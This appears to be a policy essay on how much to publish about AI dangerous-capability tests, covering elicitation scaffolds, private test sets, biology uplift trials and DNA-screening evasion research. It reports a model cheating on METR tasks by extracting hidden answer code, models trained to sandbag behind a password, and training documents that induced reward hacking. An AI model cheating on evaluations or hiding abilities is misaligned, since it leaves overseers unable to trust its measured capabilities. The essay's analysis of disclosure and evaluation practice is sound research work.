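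Two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, got far more attention. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports that PHP's maintainers had known of the underlying problem since 2024 but had found no way to exploit it. Researchers using GPT-5.6 Sol found a way in August 2026. Details leaked in October, shortly before a patch was due. In Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*, a security expert says attempted attacks rose from thousands to tens of thousands within minutes of disclosure, and soon into the millions.

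Three weeks later there were only a handful of confirmed break-ins, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026). Exploiting the flaws on a live website was harder than demonstrating an attack, and many organisations had installed the patch or taken their sites offline. As with al-Qaeda, publicity led to attempts more often than successes. The millions of attempts also don't show how many attackers there were, because one person's software can make thousands.

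None of these figures isolates the effect of publicity, because serious flaws get more press and would attract more attackers even without the coverage. To measure that effect, a study would have to compare flaws that made the news with equally serious flaws that didn't.

Developers' reports of misuse don't settle the question either. They are evidence that attackers use AI models, but they don't show whether the attackers got the idea from a published finding. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool against about thirty organisations. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first zero-day exploit that the company believed an attacker had developed with AI. According to Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026), Google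 based this belief on signs in the code, such as excessive comments and an invented severity rating.

### How far the comparison holds

Software flaws are a reasonable comparison for a finding that a model can attack computer systems, because many of the same people would use both, but a much weaker comparison for a biological finding.

Criminals who break into computers for a living already look for new flaws, so publication mostly affects which flaw they choose. With biological weapons, publicity might persuade a group to start looking, and data on software exploitation can't measure that effect. But a hacker can copy a published attack in an afternoon and try it on thousands of targets, while a biological attack takes materials, skill and time. The software data may therefore understate how much attention matters in biology and greatly overstate how quickly anyone could act on a published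 finding.

A 1.3% chance of use is also more serious when the potential harm is much larger. A company can often recover from a break-in, but few people would accept a 1.3% chance that publishing a result would lead to a pandemic.

### Would attackers notice anyway?

Some people answer that serious attackers already follow AI closely and learn nothing from a headline. The software data partly support them. In 23% of VulnCheck's cases, attackers were exploiting the flaw by the day its catalogue entry was published. Amazon's decoy servers recorded attempts to exploit the PHP flaws four days before disclosure. Google has described Chinese-linked espionage groups that quickly build exploits and share them with one another.

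But al-Qaeda was serious about doing harm and, by Zawahiri's account, hadn't noticed these weapons. An attacker can be motivated without reading technical reports. This reply works best for states and professional hackers, who are least likely to need the publicity, and worst for the middle group in Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, who could use a finding but wouldn't have discovered it themselves.

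Developers also publicise dangerous capabilities. Anthropic announced that Mythos was a leap forward in finding and exploiting flaws, and OpenAI publishes the danger levels it tests its models against. After an announcement like Anthropic's, an outside tester who reports that the same model is good at hacking draws little extra attention to it. That doesn't justify publishing anything more specific than the developer announced. It also doesn't show that the developer was right to announce it, though it may have had good reasons, such as warning customers to install patches.

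Secrecy can also attract attention. Bostrom notes that an adversary who discovers an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable, and that clumsy suppression often backfires. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

A gap in a report reveals more when testers leave things out only because a finding is dangerous. Suppose one in twenty of a group's findings is dangerous. If the group withholds its method only for those findings, every missing method marks a dangerous one. If it also withholds the method for half of its harmless findings, a missing method means only about a 10% chance of danger. If it never publishes methods, the chance is 5%, the same as for any of its findings. Testers can avoid drawing attention to dangerous findings by deciding what to leave out before they know the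 result, though they will sometimes withhold harmless material that other researchers could have used.

In its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends an approach in which the decision to name the tested model can depend on the result. This is riskier because if a group usually names its models and then omits one, readers may guess why.

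### A headline score and a named route

The Frontier Model Forum recognises that reports on biological tests can create attention hazards, but it still favours publishing most high-level results and sharing full threat models and specific weaknesses only with smaller audiences. Model K is the clearest example of why the two kinds of information are treated differently.

Suppose the testers report that Model K planned 81 of 100 difficult journeys. Someone who wants to travel without paying learns that the model is good with timetables, but would still have to think of a way to use it. Now suppose the testers report that, while planning a journey, Model K found that nobody checks tickets on the last train from a particular station. This was never secret, since any passenger on that train could have seen it, but most fare dodgers had no reason to look there. Those who read the report can now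 exploit the gap without using Model K.

Readers learn from a headline score which model can do what. If a report also names a route to harm, they learn where to look. That information remains useful after the developer withdraws the model or improves its safeguards, and it helps people who never had access to the model. The score is mostly of historical interest once nobody can use the model.

If a report gives scores for twenty narrow fields and one is far higher than the rest, the report points to that field almost as clearly as a sentence naming it would. An overall biology score would draw less attention to it. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that testers may sometimes need to keep the specific field private for this reason.

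### Published threats as training data

Published descriptions of threats can also end up in the training data of later AI models. *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu et al., 2025), the Anthropic experiment mentioned earlier, studied this using reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a fault in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. The researchers trained some models on invented documents claiming that Claude often does this, and others on documents claiming that it doesn't. Neither set contained demonstrations. For the largest model, the first set roughly doubled the rate of reward hacking in simple test environments, while the second reduced it.

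The larger set contained about 112 million words, and most of the effect had appeared after roughly 40% of it. One report on a dangerous capability and all the news stories about it would be a tiny fraction of that. Anthropic's standard training in being helpful, honest and harmless also removed the increase, within the margin of error.

The experiment was also about a model's tendencies, whereas most capability findings are about what people could do with a model. It gives more reason for caution about reports that describe a new way for AI systems themselves to misbehave, especially one that few people would think of. Even then, the researchers could privately tell the main developers, who could train their models against it.

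## Elicitation methods, scaffolds and test tasks

An outsider who has an account for Model K and has read about its score still lacks the testers' instructions and software, their hundred journeys, and their rules for what counts as a success. Testers often withhold these materials, but doing so gives less protection if outsiders can easily replace them.

The instructions and software account for the elicitation gap, the difference between 31 journeys and 81. Real models can have gaps at least as large. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* describes an early cybersecurity test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the flaws of one type. A later project, Naptime, put the same model in a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% of those flaws in a single attempt and all of them when given several.

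In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit for such gains. They measured each one by how much more computing power training would have needed to produce the same improvement. A scaffold that helps as much as training with five times the computing power, for example, has a gain of five. More recent studies mostly report the scores themselves and what the testers spent to get them.

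### What each method costs

| Method | In the railway test | Main cost to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting and settings | Instructions to list every connection first | Hours or days of trial and error |
| Tools and scaffold | A lookup tool and saved notes | Days or weeks of an engineer's time |
| Repeated attempts | Five plans for each journey | More runs, and a way to pick the right answer |
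| Larger budget | More time to work on each plan | Computing power |
| Fine-tuning | Not used, but could train on solved journeys | Good examples, and access that allows training |

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on the same questions to isolate the scaffold's effect. The questions require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder ones, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst scaffolds when attempts spoiled by a software fault were excluded, and by 14 points when they were counted as failures. For GPT-5.5, the difference was six points. The simplest scaffold also had different web tools, which may explain some of the difference.

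Repeated attempts help most when the model can find out whether it was right. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let models submit up to 999 answers to each task. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the extra submissions added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct, and nine points when it wasn't. Even the nine-point gain overstates the benefit to a real user, because the researchers counted a question as solved if any submission was right, while a user has to choose one.

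An outsider who wants to reproduce a score therefore needs an answer key or some other check. Attackers often get such a check from the target, because they can see whether a break-in worked.

A larger budget is much easier to buy. Evaluators usually measure it in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, the leading models could complete cybersecurity tasks that take a skilled person about two hours 80% of the time. With a limit of 50 million, they could complete tasks that take about 14 hours at the same success rate. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that runs at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and at most $60.

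These gains take more and more tokens, because each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 5.4 points per doubling, so the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens. Still, an attacker who cares about one task can use that many tokens more easily than testers who have to run hundreds of tasks several times each. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was still improving on simulated networks at the 100-million-token limit.

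Extra computing doesn't help on every task. McFadyen and colleagues gave models over 600 times the usual computing budget on a set of medical conversations, and the average score rose by about a third of a point. AISI thinks budgets matter most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. Testing with a large budget may therefore reveal much less about a biological capability than about a cyber one.

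Fine-tuning can bring out an ability that a model has learned to hide. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers trained models to behave like a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good demonstrations often brought the hidden ability back without the password. But somebody has to write those demonstrations, and *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* points out that nobody can train a model on examples of a kind of attack that no human has discovered.

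### One model, 62.7% and 99.9%

The clearest recent measurement of a scaffold's effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize, which runs it, tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with two scaffolds. In the standard one, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The other, called the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own system for managing long tasks, which preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and summarises the conversation when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and the cost of each run at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts.

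| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

The harness affected scores more than the reasoning setting did. Astra scored 34 points higher in OpenAI's system with reasoning effort set to none than in the standard harness at maximum effort. The higher scores also cost less to obtain, so an outsider wouldn't have needed a large budget to close this part of the elicitation gap.

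ARC Prize documents both harnesses in a public repository, and OpenAI had explained the effect in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. When OpenAI turned on two settings available to any API customer, the score rose to 38.3%. The official harness had been throwing away the model's reasoning after every move and dropping the oldest moves once the history got too long.

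The two settings were already in use in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, so ordinary users of those products had a better set-up than the official test. ARC Prize reasonably chose a minimal harness, which lets it compare models from different companies on equal terms. But a test of dangerous capabilities has a different purpose, and if the testers use a plainer set-up than the public does, outsiders may get a higher score without trying to elicit anything.

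Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, soon claimed a similar jump for a different model, with its software raising Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and it would be a reproduction rather than a rediscovery because OpenAI had already published the idea. If the claim holds up, outsiders can get the benefit without OpenAI's particular software.

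Some readers credited the model with gains that came from the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* examines a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which also appeared in TNW's own launch coverage. Sol's 7.8% came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%.

### How long a better method keeps its lead

Testers who withhold a method hope that outsiders will have to repeat the work of developing it, which can take a lot of effort. Starace notes that METR spent two to three weeks of engineers' time tuning scaffolds for just two models. A method for a dangerous task might also take months of help from specialists, and an outsider who has the model but not the specialists could get a much lower score.

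But people also reinvent methods quickly. Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* gives the example of step-by-step prompting, known as chain of thought, which appeared several times within two months of GPT-3's release. OpenAI's staff had discussed the idea before they trained the model. It didn't spread widely at first, because few people could use GPT-3 and the technique didn't yet work very well. So a method can be public for some time before many people benefit from it.

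Chain of thought is also a very general trick that anyone who chats with a model might try. Christiano expects such tricks to matter less than the laborious work of adapting models to particular fields. If he's right, his example gives little reason to think outsiders would quickly reinvent an elaborate method for one specialised task.

Expensive scaffolds don't always outperform general-purpose ones. In February, METR (2026) compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their own models. Claude Code beat METR's simple loop in 50.7% of statistical resamples with Opus 4.5, and Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5% with GPT-5. METR had built the scaffold it used with GPT-5 for o1-preview, a 2024 model, so it remained useful for at least one later generation. These results apply to software tasks done without human help,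 while people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively.

An outsider can also wait for a better model. AISI estimated that the length of cyber task the leading models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, with a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens. If a scaffold multiplies that length by g, an outsider with an ordinary scaffold would catch up in about

4.7 × log₂(g) months.

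A scaffold that doubles the task length therefore puts its user less than five months ahead. AISI raised the length from two hours to 14 with a larger budget. Someone who couldn't afford that budget would have to wait about 13 months for newer models to match the result, though most people can afford $10 a run. Someone who relies on open-weight models would have to wait longer, because those models trail the closed ones. The formula also holds only if progress continues at the same rate and is similar across tasks. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks.

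The ARC-AGI-3 results show that keeping elicitation settings secret may delay outsiders only briefly. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% in July with OpenAI's two settings, and Astra scored 62.7% in September without them. The scores come from different sets of games, but Sol had done worse on the unpublished games that Astra faced, so the comparison probably understates the improvement. Even if OpenAI had kept the settings secret, anyone with access to Astra could have passed Sol's improved score a little over a month later by using the standard harness.

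However, the method can still help with a newer model. Astra gained 37 points from OpenAI's system. On the harder questions, the most capable Claude model gained the most, although Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. AISI likewise found that newer models benefited more from large budgets than older ones. Testers with a good method may therefore stay ahead of outsiders for years as both move to better models.

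Outsiders can reach a dangerous level of capability even while the testers keep that lead. Suppose that harm becomes likely once someone can plan 80 of the hundred journeys. The testers keep their method secret, and outsiders remain at 31. Then Model L comes out, and outsiders can plan 85 with a plain request. This puts them past the dangerous level, even though the testers are still ahead at 98.

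No study seems to have followed one private scaffold across several generations of models, which would be the best way to measure how long keeping it secret offers protection. Testers could do this with a harmless task by running their scaffold on today's model, then trying each new public model with a standard scaffold until one matched the original score. The time this took would be a rough estimate of how long the protection lasts, though the estimate would be too long if an outsider invented a better scaffold sooner.

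### Private questions and threat scenarios

Testers have an ordinary scientific reason to keep their questions private. If they publish the hundred journeys with the answers, the text may end up in the training data of Model K's successor, which could then score well by reproducing memorized answers. In a 2025 call for proposals to improve capability tests, Open Philanthropy asked applicants to keep a representative set of questions unpublished and to measure how differently models perform on the public and private sets. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored 13.3% on ARC Prize's public games and 7.8% on its official test. Leaked answers might explain the difference, but the public games might also be easier.

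Another reason to keep test questions private is that a developer who knows them can prepare its model for them. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The Singapore Consensus* that, ideally, the evaluator would have no direct access to the model's weights and the developer wouldn't know exactly which tests the evaluator ran.

Neither reason has much to do with stopping criminals. A criminal doesn't need a test set, because they already know what they want the model to do and can just try it. A rival tester can write a hundred new journeys. Keeping the questions private mostly hurts honest readers, who can't check them for mistakes. In the railway test, one of the testers caught the misprinted train. If all of them had missed it, no reader could have found it in a private timetable.

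An expert-written threat scenario breaks a route to harm into steps, and evaluators test whether a model can help with each one. The scenario itself can help even someone who never uses the model.

The more useful a task is as a test, the more it may help an attacker. Open Philanthropy preferred tasks that are critical bottlenecks in a threat, meaning the difficult steps that someone would have to get past to cause a catastrophe, and wanted tests to include the hardest of these. Evaluators learn little by testing the easy steps. But a would-be attacker who saw a collection of such tasks would also learn which problems to work on, and perhaps how an expert would recognise a solution.

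Evaluators can publish harmless substitutes for dangerous test questions. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) measures how much dangerous ability becomes available when someone removes a model's safeguards. Because a set of questions about weapons of mass destruction couldn't be released, the paper estimates the model's knowledge with benign questions and multiplies the result by how often the model is willing to answer dangerous ones. A model that got 80% of the benign questions right and answered half of the dangerous ones would score 40%. Anyone can repeat this calculation, but the paper acknowledges that it would overestimate the danger if models know less about the dangerous subjects than about the benign ones.

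### Three scores from the same runs

An outsider with the same model, tasks and scaffold may still reach a different finding, because testers have to decide what counts as success. In June METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the task length, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time.

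GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model in the same scaffold, and METR's estimate depended heavily on how it treated the cheating attempts.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
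| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which helps explain the very wide interval. An outsider who didn't check for cheating could have reported more than 270 hours in good faith. Another outsider who worded the tasks differently might have seen less cheating, since METR thinks the instructions can affect how often models cheat.

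When METR assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, it also had information from OpenAI that an outsider would lack, including further test scores, the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up the Codex harness. Those further scores were part of the reason METR concluded that the model was not far ahead of other leading models. In its earlier assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied partly on OpenAI's private statements about how well testers had elicited the model's abilities. Someone who repeated every METR run would have the scores from those runs but not all the reasons for METR's conclusions.

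Keeping the scoring rules secret would do little to slow an attacker, who only needs to know whether the attack worked. It would also prevent other readers from telling whether two groups disagreed about the model or just about the rules. METR publishes the analysis code and raw data for its time horizons, so readers can rerun the analysis with different choices.

### The dispute over publishing methods

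Several groups want testers to reveal more about how they elicit capabilities. AISI asks them to report limits on tokens, turns, time and cost, so that readers can distinguish a weak model from a restrictive test. Open Philanthropy wanted clear documentation of the scaffold, prompts and other enhancements, even for tests of cyberattacks and other catastrophic risks. Christiano supports sharing some details of agent design because they are hard to separate from the results.

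By contrast, the Singapore Consensus warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive. Song and colleagues don't extend this warning to the capabilities themselves, since companies and countries may benefit from telling each other about those. Withholding a written method also doesn't guarantee that it stays with the people who developed it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* points out that evaluators who work with several companies may unintentionally carry unwritten know-how from one to another.

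The strongest argument for secrecy is that testers can conclude that people can't misuse a model only if they are better than attackers at bringing out its abilities. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* says this may require attackers to lack some of the testers' tools. Once the testers publish their best scaffold, attackers can start from it, and even a small improvement would take them beyond anything the testers had measured.

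This argument applies much more to specialised methods than to the ordinary parts of a test. Simple agent loops are public, and so is Inspect, the AISI software that METR (2026) adopted for its own evaluations. Reporting that a test used 50 million tokens and five attempts gives readers a good idea of how hard the testers tried. An attacker would also learn from these figures that persistence may work, but the figures don't reveal the prompts or code that took the specialists months to write.

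Secrecy can also keep testers from noticing that their own method is poor. OpenAI could see why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly on ARC-AGI-3 because ARC Prize's harness was open to inspection. If ARC Prize had published only the score, people might have gone on blaming the model. Testers could get some of the same scrutiny for a dangerous method by showing it to a few other trusted evaluators, although a small group is more likely to miss a mistake than everyone who uses the model.

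## Biological findings that need experts or a laboratory to check

Someone who gets a computer program from Model K can run it and soon see whether it works. A biological answer is harder to check, much like a bread recipe. Testing the recipe means baking the bread, and a beginner with a flat loaf may not know whether to blame the recipe or the kneading. Zitnik (2026) explains in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that checking a candidate answer in mathematics takes almost no time or money, so an AI system can generate huge numbers of candidates and keep the good ones. In biomedical research, each test is slow and expensive and settles only part of the question.

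The argument that outsiders can rediscover a secret finding works only if they can recognise a correct answer. In biology, a person with full access to a model could collect thousands of its answers and still not know which are right.

### From an answer to an established result

The times in this table are rough, because they depend so much on the task.

| Step | People | Time | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
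| Get an answer from the model | Anyone with access | Minutes | A computer |
| Judge whether it could work | A specialist in that narrow field | Hours or days | Sometimes specialist software |
| Try it | Someone with practised laboratory skills | Weeks or months | A laboratory and the right materials |
| Measure what happened | Someone who can use the instruments and interpret the results | Days | Instruments, or an outside laboratory |
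| Repeat it and rule out other explanations | Ideally a separate team | Weeks or months | The same again |

Expert judgement and software can't replace the later steps. In August 2026 Anthropic described a harmless project in which Claude models designed small proteins meant to stick to chosen targets, an early step in developing some drugs. Two outside laboratories got usable measurements for 1,320 designs and found that 354 stuck, according to Diario TI's *Claude dirige campañas de diseño proteico con herramientas abiertas*. None of the 90 designs for one target worked, and these failures were hard to predict from the computed scores. In another project, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to design viruses that infect only bacteria. Of the 285 designs they tested, 16 worked, according to Hindustan Times' *AI is already changing biology and medicine, but guardrails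 are necessary*.

In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) asked AI agents to make 20 decisions from real laboratory records about what to try next after a test failed. The two best agents met about 41% of the marking criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. The study was small, and each agent tried each task only once, but the results suggest that a specialist who can point out which piece of evidence matters would get much more out of these models than a novice would.

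Robots can do some of the physical work. Leading models matched or beat human experts on *ABC-Bench*, a set of biology tasks that AI agents carry out with software tools. *ABC-Bench* (2026) also reports that o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, wrote instructions that a laboratory robot used to join pieces of DNA. GPT-5 helped to design more than 36,000 experiments in six months at a robotic laboratory owned by the company Ginkgo Bioworks, with the goal of making a harmless protein more cheaply. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, points out that people chose the goal, set the limits and improved some of the ingredients. Laboratories like this make checking faster for those who can use one, but the owner can ask customers what their experiments are for.

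### The Virology Capabilities Test

In 2025 Götting and colleagues introduced the Virology Capabilities Test, whose questions are about fixing experiments that have gone wrong. It was developed by SecureBio, the nonprofit whose biology tests OpenAI used on gpt-oss. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives a newer model's results on the test. That report lists 279 questions, 172 of which need images, while Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives the total as 322.

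| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| About three dozen leading experts, each on part of the test | 22% |
| Novices using AI models | 28% |
| Recent AI models alone | 55–61% |

These figures are from Hindustan Times, which also reports that the models did about as well as teams of top virologists. METR (2026) reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had already outscored 94% of experts on questions in their own specialties.

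*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet. Across eight sets of computer-based tasks, those with models were 4.16 times as accurate. However, the models often scored much higher alone than the novices did with their help. Zhang concludes that the novices weren't getting the models' best work. They may have asked poor questions, or received good answers and chosen worse ones. Some of the gap could also come from comparing different models.

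A high score shows that a model knows a lot about laboratory problems, but *Beam Model Technical Report* states that the test doesn't measure whether someone could use the model to make a virus.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest public attempt to measure uplift in a laboratory is a trial by the nonprofit Active Site. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together, the tasks represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. About half the participants had only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off.

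Participants had 39 four-hour sessions, a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts. Nobody told them which materials to use or how to do the tasks. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Only four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 with just the internet (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, though chance could explain the difference. People with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

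After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks. They estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is consistent with no effect or some harm, though they put the probability of some benefit at about 86%.

The trial is weak evidence that the models didn't help. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is better evidence against a very large effect, at least for novices using mid-2025 models.

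The participants' experience fits the idea that novices can't tell good advice from bad. Joe Torres, who led the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to think the models had helped less, while people without models became more convinced that having one would have helped.

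A later analysis found that bad advice mattered more than the original results had suggested. In one task, participants had to choose materials from a list, which they could do at a computer. Of the 77 people with access to models, 60 asked for materials, and the trial recorded 56 as asking for the right ones. Only 12 finished the task, so the physical work looked like the main obstacle. But for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans went through the laboratory notebooks and found that many people had asked for several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right materials and a suitable method, so the success rate in the physical work was as high as 41%, compared with the 21% implied by the original count.

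Of the 48 people who asked for materials and failed, 31 had made a wrong choice that laboratory skill could not fix. Some of them might have failed anyway. They could send samples for analysis and get results within a day, so many must have known something was wrong. But a beginner can't tell from a failed result alone which earlier decision to change.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so a new trial might show more uplift. Hindustan Times reported that Active Site planned a follow-up for later in 2026, but no results seem to be public yet.

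The newer evidence is mostly about work on paper or on a computer. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a virology procedure. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that two earlier studies of written answers and attack plans found no significant benefit, and suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with laboratory work.

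In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak say they think people rely too heavily on novices' inexperience as a safeguard. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in a few weeks without supervision, and learn to recognise common failures in weeks to months. Diagnosing a failure that no manual covers takes years of practice. If they are right, the difficulty of checking protects well-documented procedures much less than new ones, because the documentation already describes a successful result.

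### Why an answer key can be more sensitive than a score

Suppose a bread recipe depends on ten decisions, such as how long to let the dough rise, and Model K gets each one right 60% of the time. If any wrong decision ruins the loaf, only about 0.6% of Model K's recipes (0.6¹⁰) will work. A baker who asks for a new recipe each time will need to bake about 165 loaves, on average, to get a good one.

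Now suppose an expert marks each decision right or wrong. The baker can keep the right ones and ask Model K again about the others, with the expert marking each new answer. The baker then needs about 17 answers in total and bakes only one loaf. If the expert writes down the ten correct decisions, the baker doesn't need Model K.

Keeping the marks secret protects less as models improve. If Model K gets each decision right 90% of the time, about 35% of its recipes work, and the baker needs only about three loaves on average to get a good one without the marks. This calculation assumes that each recipe is a fresh attempt. If the model makes the same mistake every time, the baker might never bake a good loaf without the marks, so they would be much more useful.

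The two design projects show this with real results. Someone who had the 285 virus designs but not the test results would have to try about 17 on average, in random order, to find one that worked. With the results, they could start with one of the 16 that worked. For the protein designs, the average would be about four. The proteins were harmless, and Anthropic published the designs with their measurements. If the proteins had been dangerous, readers would have learned far less from the 27% success rate than from a list of which designs worked.

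When experts grade a model's answers to test for a dangerous biological capability, any customer may be able to get the same answers from the model, but not the grades. Publishing a score of 60% may therefore be reasonable even when publishing the correct answers is not. The Frontier Model Forum draws a similar line, with overall accuracy in its public tier and private datasets in its most restricted one. Someone with an open-weight model could also fine-tune it on the graded answers to improve its other answers.

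### Groups with their own experts and laboratories

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has studied Cold War biological weapons programmes, told Hindustan Times that people who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad. This is much less of a problem for a state programme because its specialists can reject bad ideas and its laboratories can test the rest. CSIS likewise expects AI to help a well-resourced laboratory or a skilled insider more than a malicious novice.

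Even experts need a laboratory to check their plans. Anthropic found that people with doctorates planned difficult virology experiments better and faster with its Mythos and Opus models than similar people did with only the internet. But every plan contained at least one error that would have made the experiment fail, Hindustan Times reports. The models also tended to encourage experts' unworkable ideas. A state programme would probably discover these errors by trying the plans, which would take time and money that a lone novice might not have.

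In the embargo model, the adversaries that matter are therefore those who can both get an answer and check it. Suppose fifty groups can use a model, but only two have the experts and laboratories to check its answers. If each of those two has a 10% chance of establishing the result within a year, and the others have no chance, the secret would last an expected 0.90 years of a one-year embargo. If all fifty could check the answers, it would last an expected 0.19 years.

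Withholding an answer key does least to stop the two groups in this example, which may be the most dangerous ones, because they can produce their own key. It does more to stop a group like al-Qaeda in 1999, which never found the specialist it needed. Publishing the key would give such a group some of the specialist's knowledge.

### Microsoft's Paraphrase Project

Laboratories often order custom DNA from specialist companies, many of which use software to check each order for sequences linked to known toxins or pathogens. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* calls synthesis a key choke point because it turns a digital design into physical material.

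In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wondered whether AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software no longer recognised them. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this to rewording a sentence while keeping its meaning. Horvitz and his colleague Bruce Wittmann generated designs with openly available tools, and two DNA companies helped them test the screening. According to Heise's *Study*, the project eventually produced more than 75,000 variants of dangerous proteins, which four commercial screening systems sometimes failed to recognise.

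The researchers didn't make any of the proteins. Hindustan Times reports that they had been warned that doing so might look like developing biological weapons. Their finding is therefore about screening software, and they could check it on a computer. Nobody has publicly established which of the designs would work as toxins, and even a complete leak of the project's files would not have revealed this.

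According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025), the team then worked in confidence for ten months with DNA companies, biosecurity groups and others to develop patches for the software. The team delayed publication until companies had widely adopted the patches. The paper, by Wittmann and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in October 2025, about two years after the project began.

Government agencies and biosecurity experts disagreed about how much to publish. Some wanted full openness so that other scientists could repeat the work, while others wanted more restraint. The team sorted its data and code into several tiers by how dangerous they were. Researchers can apply for access through the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit that checks who they are and why they want the material. Approved users sign agreements that include confidentiality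 terms, and the material can be released more widely once the risk falls.

The delay had a good chance of helping, because the people who could repair the software were few enough to contact privately.

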